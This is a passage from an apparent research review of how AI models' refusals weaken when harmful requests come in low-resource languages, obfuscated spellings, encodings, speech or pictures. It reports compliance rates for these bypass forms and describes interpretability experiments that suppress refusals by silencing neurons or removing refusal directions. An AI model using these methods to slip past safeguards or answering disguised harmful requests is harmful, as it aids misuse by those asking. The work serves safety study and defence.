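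The automated judge may also have missed many harmful answers. It agreed with native speakers on only 65.1% of a sample, with agreement ranging from 57.0% in Amharic to 79.8% in Swahili. Native speakers judged 25.7% of GPT-5.2's answers in the sample harmful, more than twice the judge's highest average for that model on any of the three sets of requests. The sample may have contained harder requests, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

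Older, smaller models had even wider gaps. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LASA*, found that Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to 6.5% of requests in English, 39.5% in Bengali and 71% in Swahili, across two sets of translated requests. They also trained a classifier to recognise harmful requests from a layer inside the model where representations depend more on meaning than on language. They trained it on English, Chinese and Korean, but it also worked in Swahili, and its accuracy rose with the model's general competence in Swahili before levelling off. Harmful requests may therefore become easier to detect as a model gets better at a language, which would counteract a growing gap if the model's refusals used that signal.

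If partial reading weakens safeguards, adding familiar words should strengthen them. Akinode and colleagues mixed English into the African-language versions of their locally written requests. Claude Haiku 4.5's off-target replies fell by about 15 percentage points and its harmful answers by about 8, so it understood more of the requests and refused more of them. The other models also gave fewer off-target replies, but their rates of harmful answers changed less.

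Mixing languages had a different effect when requests were spoken. In *SpeechJBB*, the audio models answered 70.9% of harmless requests in a single language and 55.7% of those that mixed two. Compliance with harmful requests rose from 16.4% to 20.9%, although loss of understanding alone should have reduced it. If the share of harmless requests answered roughly estimates u, then h rose from about 23% to 38%. The estimate is imperfect because models also refuse some harmless requests they understand, but it suggests that safeguards weakened more than understanding did.

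A form can also seem partly readable because some models read it well and others hardly at all. In Maddula's study, Gemma 2 9B failed to understand 3% of requests with digits in place of letters, compared with 84.33% for Mistral 7B. Gemma's harmful compliance still fell, from 12.00% in plain text to 2.33%. A sixth model, GPT-OSS 20B, failed to understand 4% of these requests and gave harmful help with 1.67%, compared with 1.00% in plain text. Maddula reported its results separately because some of its responses used different settings. Gemma and GPT-OSS could read the altered spelling, and their safeguards held.

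### Forms that models hardly read

Harmful compliance almost disappeared on encoded text, mainly because the model that most often gave harmful answers could rarely read it. Mistral 7B gave 273 of the 343 harmful answers to plain-text requests. When the requests were encoded, it failed to understand 96.67% of them and gave harmful help with none. Encoding turned 299 harmful answers into comprehension failures, and at least 263 of those must therefore have been Mistral's. Gemma 2 9B failed to understand 16.33% of the encoded requests and responded safely to 83.00%, although some of those safe responses may have been refusals of text it had not fully decoded.

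The table traces the 343 responses that gave harmful help when the request was in plain text. The last column counts harmful answers to altered requests where the same model had not answered the plain-text version harmfully.

| Altered form | Still harmful | Became safe | Became comprehension failure | Became indeterminate | Newly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emojis | 278 | 65 | 0 | 0 | 26 |
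| Invisible characters | 240 | 102 | 1 | 0 | 18 |
| Look-alike letters | 207 | 82 | 51 | 3 | 46 |
| Several changes combined | 32 | 65 | 235 | 11 | 4 |
| Digits for letters | 26 | 67 | 242 | 8 | 10 |
| Encoded text | 0 | 34 | 299 | 10 | 2 |

The newly harmful answers are consistent with a gap in coverage. As expected from such a gap, they are more common in the forms that models could mostly read, but in every form more answers changed from harmful to safe than the reverse. Some of the changes in both directions are probably due to chance, because each model answered each request only once and its answers vary between attempts.

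The near-zero rates for the three hardest forms may also be slightly too low. A human annotator checked 29 responses in these forms that the automated judge had labelled comprehension failures. The annotator confirmed 19, relabelled six as safe and two as indeterminate, and found harmful compliance in the other two. This sample is too small to support an estimate, but the judge labelled 2,048 responses in these forms comprehension failures and only 74 harmful, so even a small error rate could matter.

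The study's overall rates largely describe one model, Mistral 7B, which produced 1,053 of the 1,232 harmful answers across all seven forms. Maddula ran compressed versions of the models, and the compression may have made them worse at reading altered text. He also asked three of them to keep answers to 75 words. The study included no harmless requests to show how well the models handled each form in general. The results therefore show that small models struggle with encoded text, but not whether their safeguards would work if they could read it.

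Less widely used languages can produce a milder version of the same pattern. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, four modestly sized models recovered 99.2% of users' goals in English but between 10.0% and 48.4% in four lower-resource languages. Harmful answers fell from 64.3% in English to 52.7% in the other four, while failures to produce a usable answer rose from 8.2% to 22.0%. Genuine refusals stayed near 25%, so they don't explain the fall in harmful answers. In the lower-resource languages, the models gave harmful answers more often than they recovered the goal, so the recovery test probably underestimates what they understood while answering.

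### Are the answers accurate enough to be dangerous?

Even when a model answers a harmful request in an unusual form, it may get the details wrong. If so, a rise in harmful compliance would overstate the danger. Checking dangerous instructions for accuracy is difficult and risky, so Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, used mathematics and biology questions with known answers. They made models refuse these subjects, applied eight methods of getting past the refusals and scored the answers that resulted. They measured the loss as

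loss = (original accuracy − accuracy after bypassing the refusal) / original accuracy.

A fall in accuracy from 80% to 60%, for example, is a loss of 25%. Losses ranged from very little to 92%, even among methods that were similarly good at getting models to answer. The largest losses came from methods in which another model rewrote the request, so they may be due more to changes in the question than to trouble reading an unusual form.

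Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence on encodings in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. They tested 28 jailbreak methods, 19 of which used encodings, on harmless biology questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while the stronger Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% at maximum reasoning effort. In a check of three models, accuracy correlated strongly (0.793) with how often the model successfully decoded the question.

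The objection is therefore much weaker for a model that reads the form well than for one that reads it poorly, and the argument from mismatched generalization predicts little harmful compliance from the latter anyway. Accuracy still fell more on tasks that needed several steps of reasoning, with an average loss of 21.8% on the benchmark that relied most on reasoning and 12.0% on the one that relied least. Zhu and colleagues used the best result from ten ways of asking each question, so their figures describe what a persistent user could obtain. They did not test ordinary translation, and it is uncertain how accurate Haiku's many harmful answers in Yoruba were.

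Some content, such as an insult or a false rumour, can do harm without being accurate or technically detailed. Three of the four categories used by Anyanwu and colleagues were of this kind (abusive language, political manipulation and cultural stereotypes). The fourth was harmful instructions, where accuracy matters most, and it drew harmful answers at the same rate in English and Pidgin, 27%. The overall rise in harmful answers in Pidgin therefore came from the other three categories.

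## What changes inside the model when the input form changes?

When a harmful request arrives as a picture, the mechanism that produces refusals usually still works, but the request often fails to activate it. This is the main result of experiments on models' internal states, most of which use open vision-language models because researchers need a model's weights to read or change those states.

### Activations and refusal directions

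A language model processes its input in a series of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of several thousand numbers, called activations, for every token. In most such models, a token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. Only the last token's vector can draw on the whole input, and the model uses it to produce the first word of its answer. Studies of refusal therefore usually look at the last token.

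The usual way to find a refusal direction is to compare two averages. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, started with harmful and harmless typed instructions. They kept the harmful ones that the model refused and the harmless ones that it answered, and calculated

d = μ(refused) − μ(answered),

where each μ is the average activation of one group at a given layer. They were following a method that Arditi and colleagues had published in 2024 for text models. Dividing d by its length gives a direction of length 1, written d̂. The dot product h·d̂ then measures how far any activation h lies towards refusal.

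Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and the averages are (1, 4) for refused requests and (1, 1) for answered ones. Then d is (0, 3) and d̂ is (0, 1). A new request with activation (5, 3) scores 3, which is closer to the refused average of 4 than to the answered average of 1. Its first number, which might represent the topic, does not affect the score.

A high score along d̂ does not show that the direction affects whether the model refuses. The refused requests were also harmful, so the direction might only track violent vocabulary. To test for a cause, researchers change the activation while the model is running and let the later layers run as usual. If pushing a harmless request along d̂ makes the model refuse it, the direction affects refusal. Researchers also need a control, such as a push of the same size in a random direction, because any large change might disrupt the model.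 Even with a good control, the test shows only that the direction can produce a refusal, and ordinary refusals may have a different cause.

### Harmful pictures outside the refusal boundary

*MMAligner* applied this approach to the four open models that had refused fewer harmful requests when a picture carried part of the request. The researchers computed a refusal direction from text alone, at the layer where refused and harmless text differed most. They then pushed each of 20 harmless inputs along that direction until the model switched from answering to refusing. They used the median distance, τ, as the refusal boundary and estimated it separately for text alone and for text with pictures.

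For an input x with a picture, the position along the direction is

s(x) = (h(x) − μ(safe))·d̂,

where μ(safe) is the average activation for harmless inputs with pictures. The input is inside the boundary if s(x) is greater than τ. The table compares the share of harmful requests inside the boundary with the share that the model refused.

| Model | Text: inside boundary (%) | Text: refused (%) | With picture: inside boundary (%) | With picture: refused (%) |
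|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 31.89 | 41.56 | 0.00 | 0.62 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 31.79 | 30.35 | 0.01 | 4.01 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 91.56 | 82.00 | 42.59 | 49.79 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 88.99 | 76.23 | 51.85 | 49.28 |

The two measures fall together, so position along the text direction is a fair guide to how often each model refuses. (The 0.01% for LLaVA-NeXT is probably a slip, since one of the 972 requests would be 0.10%.)

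The researchers also checked that the direction of the push mattered. For each model, they took 50 harmless inputs with pictures and pushed each one by the distance τ in three directions. The models refused 68% to 92% of the inputs pushed towards refusal, 0% to 8% of those pushed the opposite way, and 0% to 18% of those pushed at right angles. A median threshold should tip only about half of similar inputs into refusal, so the estimated boundaries probably lie somewhat beyond the true ones.

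This experiment shows that moving a model's internal state along the text direction can still produce a refusal when a picture is present. The researchers go further and say that harmful inputs with pictures fall on the wrong side of a "text-derived refusal boundary". However, they derived only the direction from text and had to use inputs with pictures to locate the boundary for those inputs. The experiment also made the model refuse harmless inputs, so it remains unclear whether the model fails to refuse harmful ones only because they fall short of the boundary.

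### Using text directions on pictures

D'Incà and colleagues tested whether refusal directions derived from text also separate unsafe pictures from safe ones. They asked three models to caption both kinds and amplified the part of each activation along the text direction. In most layers, this made the models refuse more of the unsafe pictures than the safe ones. It also caused many mistaken refusals, and at one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the model refused 96.4% of the safe pictures.

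The cause was an offset shared by all pictures, which put both safe and unsafe ones well towards refusal. The researchers estimated the offset by averaging the activations for randomly coloured images with no content, then subtracted it. Afterwards, unsafe pictures lay closer to refused text, and safe ones lay closer to answered text.

The subtraction also mattered when the researchers used the direction to change a model's behaviour. Molmo2, another open model, normally refused almost none of the pictures. With the full method, it refused 68.1% of the unsafe pictures and 7.3% of the safe ones. Without the subtraction, it refused nearly all of both (97.1% of the unsafe and 99.2% of the safe).

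This result and *MMAligner*'s finding that harmful inputs with pictures looked too safe could both be true, though the two studies mostly used different models. *MMAligner* measured each harmful input against the average harmless input with a picture, which removes any shift shared by all inputs with pictures. As an invented example, suppose harmless text scores 0, harmful text scores 10 and the model refuses text that scores above 6. Adding a picture might raise every score by 8 and move the boundary to 14. A harmless picture would then score 8, and a harmful picture whose danger registers weakly might score 11. The harmful picture would be further towards refusal than harmful text, yet the model would answer it. A raw score along the text direction therefore cannot be used to compare the harmfulness of text and pictures.

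Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*, measured the average change in a model's activations when a harmless image was added to a request. They then subtracted that change from the activations for harmful inputs with pictures. Their main test used 63 inputs that LLaVA-1.5-7B had refused as text. With pictures, it refused 15.9% of them. Subtracting the change raised this to 61.9%, while subtracting a random direction of the same size left it at 15.9%. Across five models, with three layers tested in each, subtracting the picture's change increased refusals clearly more than subtracting a random direction in 13 of 15 cases.

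Those figures come from searching the start of each answer for stock refusal phrases. By that measure, subtracting the change raised refusals by an average of 41 percentage points across the 15 cases. When a judge model read the answers, the average gain was only 8 points, because the judge already counted 81% to 95% of the answers from before the subtraction as refusals. Much of the apparent recovery may therefore be a change from evasive answers to explicit refusals.

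Yin and colleagues also found that harmless and harmful pictures moved activations in much the same direction. At the layer used in the main test, the cosine similarity between the two average changes was 0.949, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. Most of the consistent change therefore came from the presence of a picture. The harmless-picture change was much less similar to a refusal direction derived from text, with an average similarity of 0.35 over the 15 cases. The similarity was above zero in every case, so the two directions are related. However, removing one is a different operation from moving along the other.

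### From danger in a picture to refusal

A model might recognise a danger in a picture without that recognition having much effect on whether it refuses. Xiao and colleagues inspected failed answers that suggested this, and looked for signs of it inside Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B. They paired each of 300 pictures with two typed requests, one that named the harmful activity and one that only referred to the picture. The two versions had similar positions on an axis representing meaning, but the one that named the activity lay much further towards refusal.

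The researchers then examined attention, which lets a model draw on earlier tokens. At each layer, a token assigns weights to the tokens it can use, and these weights add up to 1. In typed requests that the models refused, harmful words received on average 16.23% of the attention to text. In failed cases with harmless text and an unsafe image, the parts of the image linked to harm received 2.98% of the attention to the image.

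The two percentages are shares of different totals, so they don't show that a model gives danger over five times as much attention in text. An image usually has far more tokens than a short request. If a model spread its attention evenly, one harmful word in a 12-token request would receive 8.3% of the text attention, and a weapon covering 20 of an image's 770 tokens would receive 2.6% of the image attention. In these examples, 16.23% would be about twice the even share for text, and 2.98% would be slightly above the even share for the image. If the weapon covered only ten tokens, 2.98% would also be more than twice the even share. Xiao and colleagues do not give the token counts needed to make this correction.

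The comparison has other weaknesses. The researchers found harmful words by matching them against a list, but they had to infer the meaning of image tokens with a separate tool, which could miss some harmful ones. They also compared text the models refused with pictures the models failed to refuse, so the gap may partly reflect whether the models refused rather than the form of the input. A better comparison would use refused and unrefused requests with the same kinds of picture. Even then, attention weights would not show whether the information the model drew from each part of the input changed its answer.

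An intervention in the same study gives stronger evidence. The researchers subtracted the average activation for failed picture cases from the average for refused harmful text, then added the difference to the failed cases. They measured the effect with

R = log[p / (1 − p)],

where p is the total probability that the model's next token begins a refusal. Adding the difference raised R at many layers, so these inputs could trigger refusal after a suitable change. At one layer in each model, just before the layers most closely tied to refusal, the rise was much larger for the dangerous inputs than for harmless questions about pictures.

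This selective effect could mean that the change helped the models act on a danger they had already partly detected. But part of the effect is arithmetic, because adding the difference to the failed cases moves their average exactly onto the average for refused text, while harmless questions end up somewhere else. A cleaner test would calculate the difference from one set of pictures and apply it to dangerous and harmless pictures from another set.

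### Finding the neurons behind refusals

Li and colleagues looked for smaller parts of the model that cause refusals. By "neuron" they mean a single number in one component of one layer. Their ten vision-language models each have about a million candidates, far too many to test individually, so they narrowed them down in three stages:

1. They compared activations for harmful requests that the model refused with those for harmless requests that it answered. This left about 2,000 neurons per model whose values differed unusually strongly between the two groups.
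2. They tested up to 500 of the strongest candidates by replacing each neuron's value with its average on harmless requests. If the neuron helped cause refusals, the probability of starting a refusal should fall. They averaged the effect over 250 harmful requests and compared it with the effect of changing 300 control neurons, correcting for the large number of tests.
3. They held the confirmed neurons at their harmless averages and repeated the search twice. Models often have backup neurons that matter only when the main ones stop working.

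In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the first search found 76 neurons, and the next two found another 22 and 7. The totals ranged from 48 to 130 across the ten models and averaged 88, or less than 0.01% of all neurons.

Silencing these neurons greatly reduced refusals in some models. The table shows refusal rates for two kinds of request used in the team's behavioural experiments. Rates for typed harmful requests are averaged over all eight image conditions, including the one with no image.

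| Model | Typed harmful request: before (%) | After silencing (%) | Harmful scene with neutral text: before (%) | After silencing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 84.8 | 12.8 | 62.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 98.3 | 87.2 | 89.2 | 74.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98.3 | 90.3 | 93.4 | 60.7 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 72.5 | 7.5 | 10.4 | 10.6 |
| Average of all ten models | 91.8 | 48.9 | 65.3 | 45.6 |

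Silencing the neurons did not broadly damage the models, since scores on a broad knowledge test changed by no more than 0.3 percentage points in the seven models that took it. But it sometimes changed how a model worded its refusals more than whether it refused. On another set of harmful typed requests, Qwen3.5-9B's refusals fell by 30.5 points when counted by a search for stock phrases, but by only 7.5 points when counted by a judge. The rates in the table come from the judge, so this problem affects them less.

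The team then ran the same search on pictures. They gave each model 2,417 harmful and 2,417 safe pictures, always with the same neutral request, so that any difference had to come from the picture. They found no more than nine neurons in any model. In the eight models where they found any, silencing those neurons reduced refusals of similar pictures by 2.8 to 40 points. The effect largely disappeared on new pictures, where the biggest fall was 6.3 points and refusals sometimes rose.

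In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a single neuron accounted for a 40-point fall on the original kind of picture, but silencing it had no effect on the new set. The neuron may have responded to something common in the original pictures, most of which came from one source, rather than to danger in general.

Li and colleagues conclude that visual safety is "diffuse", meaning that it does not depend on a few individual neurons. The clearest support comes from Gemma-4-31B, which refused over 90% of the harmful pictures by a keyword count even though none of its neurons passed the test. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking also had none, but it refused so few of the pictures that there was little refusal behavior to trace to neurons. A diffuse safeguard can therefore work well, but it is harder to locate by changing one neuron at a time.

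### Five directions or fifty?

Li and colleagues report a similar contrast in the number of directions involved, with about five capturing text safety and at least 50 needed for visual safety. They found the directions that best separated harmful from safe activations at one layer, removed increasing numbers of them and measured how far refusals fell. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they also removed equal numbers of random directions. The last column for each input type shows the fall in refusals from removing the selected directions minus the fall from removing random ones.

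| Directions removed | Text: change in refusals (points) | Text: random directions | Text: difference | Pictures: change in refusals (points) | Pictures: random directions | Pictures: difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −30 | −5 | −25 |
| 5 | −5 | −1 | −4 | −33 | −11 | −22 |
| 50 | −6 | −3 | −3 | −53 | −25 | −28 |
| 100 | −7 | −3 | −4 | −43 | −16 | −27 |

Removing five directions lowered the model's refusals of text requests by only five points, and removing more did not increase the effect. Silencing 105 neurons in the same model lowered its refusals of typed harmful requests by 72 points. The five directions therefore capture most of what this method could measure, but only a small part of what makes the model refuse text.

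The visual result is also weak evidence that visual safety in this model needs 50 directions. Removing one direction lowered refusals by 30 points and removing 50 lowered them by 53, but removing 50 random directions also lowered them by 25. Once the drop from removing the same number of random directions is subtracted, the effect is about as large with one direction (25 points) as with 50 (28 points).

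The pattern looks clearer in some other models. In Qwen3-VL-2B, for example, the visual effect grew from 7 points with five directions to 42 points with 50 directions. But there was no comparison with random directions, so it is hard to tell how much of that growth is specific to safety. The neuron experiments are better evidence for a difference between text and pictures, because they used the same controls for both and tested the results on new inputs.

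### How a blank image changes the decision

Adding a blank image changed how readily many models refused, even though the image contained nothing dangerous. Zhang and colleagues used the order of the input to narrow down where this effect arises. In 19 of their 22 settings, the image came after the typed request. A left-to-right model processes each token using only that token and earlier ones, so the activations for the request's tokens are exactly the same with and without the image. The refusal threshold still shifted clearly in 14 of those 19 settings, so the image must have acted through its own tokens or later ones.

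Next, they blocked every token after the image from attending to it. The image stayed in the input, so the input's length did not change. If the effect depends on attention to the image, blocking that attention should bring refusals back towards their text-only level.

| Model | Requests | Refused as text (%) | With blank image (%) | With attention to the image blocked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
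| MiMo-VL-7B-RL | Harmful | 93.9 | 67.9 | 96.0 |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL | Harmless | 42.6 | 19.9 | 52.7 |
| Clean LLaVA | Harmful | 61.1 | 29.2 | 55.0 |
| Clean LLaVA | Harmless | 20.0 | 4.6 | 9.1 |
| Mixed LLaVA | Harmful | 87.0 | 95.6 | 91.0 |
| Mixed LLaVA | Harmless | 54.3 | 67.8 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Harmless | 46 | 82 | 55 |
| Kimi-VL | Harmless | 10 | 26 | 17 |

Blocking attention to the image reversed at least part of the effect in the first four models. Kimi-VL changed in the same direction, but with only 100 requests the result was not clear. MiMo-VL refused more often with the block than with text alone. The image's content could not have caused the extra refusals, because the block prevented it from affecting the answer. The block itself or the change in the later tokens' positions may have caused them.

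The two LLaVA models received the image before the request, so blocking attention also changed how they processed the request. For those models, the test cannot show whether the image affected how they read the request or only their final decision.

A third test used a refusal direction calculated from typed requests. The researchers measured each input's position along this direction just before the model began to answer, then used the relationship between position and refusal in text to predict how the image would affect refusals. The prediction accounted for 81% of the observed fall in refusals of harmless requests in Clean LLaVA and 56% of the rise in Qwen3-VL-8B. For MiMo-VL, it predicted a fall about twice as large as the actual one. In Kimi-VL and Mixed LLaVA, the position barely changed even though refusals rose by 19.0 and 15.2 points, so the direction calculated from text did not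 capture what the image changed in those models.

Finally, the researchers measured the average change that the blank image made to Qwen3-VL-8B's internal state at the last input token. They ran this test on only one model. When they added that change to 100 harmless typed requests without the image, refusals rose from 44 to 65. When they removed it from requests with the image, refusals fell from 81 to 64. Random changes of the same size had no clear effect. The change at that single token therefore produced about half of the image's effect.

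These results bear on whether the image changes how harmful a request seems to the model or how much harm the model tolerates, which refusal rates could not settle. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work on text models that found a harmfulness signal at the end of the request and a separate refusal signal at the end of the whole input. An image that follows the request cannot change the first signal. This makes a change in the decision more likely than a change in how harmful the request seemed. But the model could reassess the harm at a later token, and the researchers make no claim about its judgement of harm.

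Yin and colleagues subtracted a picture's average effect from LLaVA-1.5-7B, which made the model refuse more often. A similar subtraction made Qwen3-VL-8B refuse less often. The results are consistent because the picture had made LLaVA refuse less and Qwen refuse more. Removing an image's effect is therefore not a general way to make a model safer.

### A middle layer organised by meaning

Changing the language of a request may affect a model differently from adding a picture. Yang and colleagues gave models the same requests in several languages and looked at how the activations grouped together at each layer. They used the silhouette score. For one activation,

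silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is its average distance from the others in its own group and b is its average distance from those in the nearest other group. A score near 1 means that the groups are tight and well separated.

The researchers calculated the score twice for each layer, once grouping activations by language and once by request. In the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, activations grouped mainly by language. In the middle layers, the English, Swahili and Bengali versions of a request clustered together, apart from other requests. Grouping by language returned in the later layers, as the model prepared to answer in a particular language. The researchers call the layer where meaning most outweighs language the "semantic bottleneck". They found similar patterns in other models.

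In the earlier toy classifier, refusal depended on how strongly the model registered a harmful meaning and how much weight it gave that meaning. The bottleneck suggests that meaning can register in a shared form across languages. If refusals are still weaker in Swahili, the later layers may be using that meaning poorly. This would fit the finding that a classifier trained on three languages could recognise harmful Swahili requests at the bottleneck layer. It would also fit Yang and colleagues' finding that, after safety training in English, Chinese and Korean by six existing methods, Qwen2.5-7B still gave harmful answers to 44% to 57% of harmful Swahili requests in one test.

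The silhouette scores only describe how activations are arranged, though. Two versions of a request can have activations that are close together but still differ in the few features that matter for refusal. Researchers could test this by taking a harmful request that a model refuses in English but answers in Swahili, and replacing the middle-layer activation for the Swahili version with the one for the English version. If the model then refused, the Swahili activation must have lacked something required for refusal. If it still answered, the fault would probably lie in later layers. Yang and colleagues studied languages, so their result does not show that pictures reach the same shared layer.

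### Are "intact but not triggered" and "diffuse" compatible?

*MMAligner* describes a working refusal mechanism that harmful pictures do not trigger, while Li and colleagues describe visual safety as diffuse. Both accounts can be true if they concern different parts of the process. A model might have one compact refusal mechanism that harmful words activate strongly and many separate visual features activate weakly. Researchers would then find the mechanism when searching with text but find very little when searching with pictures.

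Li and colleagues' results partly support this. Silencing the neurons they had identified using text also reduced refusals of harmful pictures paired with neutral text by an average of 20 points. At least some refusals of pictures therefore depend on the same neurons as refusals of text.

The accounts would conflict if many refusals of pictures used a separate route. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, about 61% of refusals of harmful scenes remained after the silencing, compared with 15% of refusals of typed harmful requests, which could be evidence of such a route. In Qwen3.5-9B the pattern was reversed, with 65% remaining for scenes and 92% for typed requests. Other neurons that the search missed could explain either result, so these rates alone do not show whether a separate route exists.

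A more decisive experiment would combine the two methods in one model, such as Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which both teams studied. Researchers would take harmful requests that the model refuses as text but answers when they come with a picture, and push the picture versions along the text refusal direction until the model refuses. They would then repeat the push with the text safety neurons silenced. The push would have to come before the layers that contain most of those neurons, or it could bypass them. The researchers would also need to apply the same procedure to harmless typed requests, to see how much of the push's effect depends on the neurons in text. As a control, they would need to silence an equal number of random neurons.

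If silencing the text neurons removed the new refusals as thoroughly for pictures as for text, both would depend on the same mechanism, and "diffuse" would describe only the visual signals that feed into it. If far more refusals remained for pictures, the model would have another way to turn visual input into a refusal. The researchers could then test whether the model normally uses it by silencing the text neurons while the model processes pictures it already refuses without a push.

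## Will larger models or better training close the gap?

Larger and newer models often keep more of their refusals when a harmful request changes form, but there are exceptions, and some of the improvement may come from refusing more requests of every kind. Fixes aimed at a particular form have had larger effects, and several reduce harmful answers to requests in that form to nearly zero. Tests for side effects have mostly used ordinary questions, which can miss a rise in refusals of harmless requests that sound risky.

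### Larger and newer models

If models learn to read new forms faster than their safety training extends to those forms, larger models could have wider gaps. The blank-image test bears on part of this question by measuring how much the mere presence of a picture changes refusals. Zhang and colleagues ran it on four standard editions of Qwen3-VL and on a reasoning edition of the 8-billion-parameter model (parameters are the numbers that training adjusts). The table shows the shift from the blank image and the shift from neutral filler text sent without an image. A positive shift means that the model became stricter.

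| Qwen3-VL edition | Harmless requests refused: text (%) | With blank image (%) | Shift from blank image | 95% interval | Shift from filler text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 40.0 | 74.1 | +0.73 | +0.62 to +0.84 | −0.05 |
| 4B | 46.9 | 61.3 | +0.38 | +0.29 to +0.50 | +0.03 |
| 8B | 50.3 | 77.6 | +0.52 | +0.40 to +0.65 | −0.08 |
| 32B | 40.6 | 42.5 | +0.09 | +0.01 to +0.17 | +0.37 |
| 8B, reasoning | 50.8 | 27.8 | −0.54 | −0.66 to −0.44 | −0.08 |

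The image hardly affected the largest model, the 32B, and its small shift is no longer clear after a correction for the number of models tested. But the filler text shifted the 32B much more than it shifted the other models. The image also shifted the 8B model more than the 4B. The two 8B editions differ by 1.06, more than the 0.64 between the smallest and largest standard editions, so how developers train a model after its basic design is fixed can matter more than its size.

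The other large models in the study give some further evidence that scale helps. The shift was +0.13 for Muse-Glimmer-30B, and −0.12 and +0.03 for Qwen3.8-27B with reasoning off and on, while the smaller models ranged from −0.95 to +0.76. But three large models is a small sample, and a small shift does not rule out a real change. With reasoning off, the blank image cut Qwen3.8-27B's refusals of harmless requests from 81.4% to 71.1%. Its refusals of harmful requests stayed near 99%, where estimates of the threshold are rough, so the overall shift was unclear.

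How a model acquires vision might also matter. LLaVA-1.5 attaches a vision encoder to an existing language model. A natively multimodal model learns from text and pictures together from an early stage, which could tie its refusals to both. Qwen3.5's developers presented it as a move towards native multimodality. The standard blank image did not clearly shift Qwen3.5-9B, but it clearly shifted both LLaVA-1.5 versions, in opposite directions. However, a larger blank image loosened Qwen3.5-9B by 0.29, and four small ones loosened it by 0.34. The models also differ in age, size and safety training, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of learning vision early.

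Results from three generations of similarly sized Qwen models suggest that the gap for harmful pictures has narrowed. In the VISAFE-EVAL tests described earlier, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate was 22.7 points lower for neutral requests shown with a harmful scene than for typed harmful requests. The gap was 9.1 points for Qwen3-VL-8B and 4.9 points for Qwen3.5-9B. But Qwen3.5-9B also refuses more readily. In Zhang and colleagues' tests with reasoning off, it refused 87.4% of the harmless requests as text, compared with 50.3% for Qwen3-VL-8B, and it was worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones (a d′ of 1.25 against 1.86). A model that refuses nearly everything that sounds risky will have a small gap between typed requests and requests with pictures, even if its safeguards haven't improved.

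Newer commercial models also did better in the African-language tests by Akinode and colleagues. The gap between English and the African languages was much smaller for GPT-5.2 than for GPT-4o, and much smaller for Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 than for the small Haiku 4.5. Size and generation change together in these comparisons. Haiku 4.5 had a much wider gap than GPT-4o despite being newer, so a later release date doesn't guarantee a smaller gap.

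Scale helps less consistently with dangers that appear only when text and picture are combined. On SIUO, which tests for these dangers, Xiao and colleagues found that Gemma-3's unsafe answers fell from 68.86% at 12B to 59.88% at 27B, while Qwen3-VL's rose from 46.70% at 8B to 54.49% at 32B. SIUO has only 167 requests, so that rise amounts to 13 answers and could be chance. On FigStep, which puts harmful requests in a picture as written words, the larger version of each model did better. This could mean scale helps more when the harm is explicit than when a model must infer it.

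Scale might help by making harm easier to detect. Yang and colleagues fitted a curve to results from Qwen2.5 models of different sizes:

accuracy at detecting harm in Swahili = c·(1 − a·e^(−b·x)).

Here x is a model's score on a general knowledge test in Swahili, and a, b and c are constants fitted to the data. Accuracy rises quickly at first and then levels off near c. The curve fits closely (R² = 0.988), but a close fit is easier to get with three adjustable constants and only a handful of models. The result is also for a separate classifier that reads the model's internal states. Those states can contain a detectable sign of harm that the model doesn't act on, so several of the repairs try to strengthen the link between that sign and refusal.

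### Training pictures into the refusal boundary

*MMAligner* takes its name from a repair based on its finding that harmful requests with pictures often fall outside a model's refusal boundary. The repair retrains the model so that they fall inside. For a harmful input x, let δ be its position along the refusal direction minus the position of the boundary, so that δ is positive inside. Training reduces two penalties:

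lower penalty = log(1 + e^(−δ))

upper penalty = [max(0, δ)]²

The lower penalty is large when the input is outside the boundary and shrinks as the input moves inside. The upper penalty grows as the input moves further past the boundary, because a very large push can stop the model from writing sensible text. If the two penalties had equal weight, they would balance at a δ of about 0.2, just inside. A second step alternates with this one and penalises any change in the activations of harmless inputs with pictures. The researchers trained each model on 200 pairs from MM-SafetyBench and tested it on the other 772 harmful requests with pictures. They used Llama Guard Vision, a safety classifier, to check whether the answers were harmless.

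| Model | Refused before (%) | Refused after (%) | Answers judged harmless before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 25.39 | 100.00 | 61.40 | 100.00 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 29.15 | 99.22 | 72.28 | 99.87 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 36.53 | 100.00 | 86.01 | 100.00 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 61.25 | 100.00 | 90.03 | 100.00 |

The starting refusal rates don't match. LLaVA-1.5 had refused 0.62% of the full 972 requests in the same study, or about six, yet 25.39% of the 772 would be 196. The inputs or the scoring must have differed between the two experiments, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, though the near-total refusal after training is not.

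The repair also carried over to requests outside its training set. The models refused at least 99.8% of harmful inputs from VLGuard and an average of 98.54% of a set designed to get past refusals. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same 200 pairs had reached only 67.26% on MM-SafetyBench. Average scores fell by about 1.1% on MMBench and 1.6% on MMStar, which test general ability with pictures.

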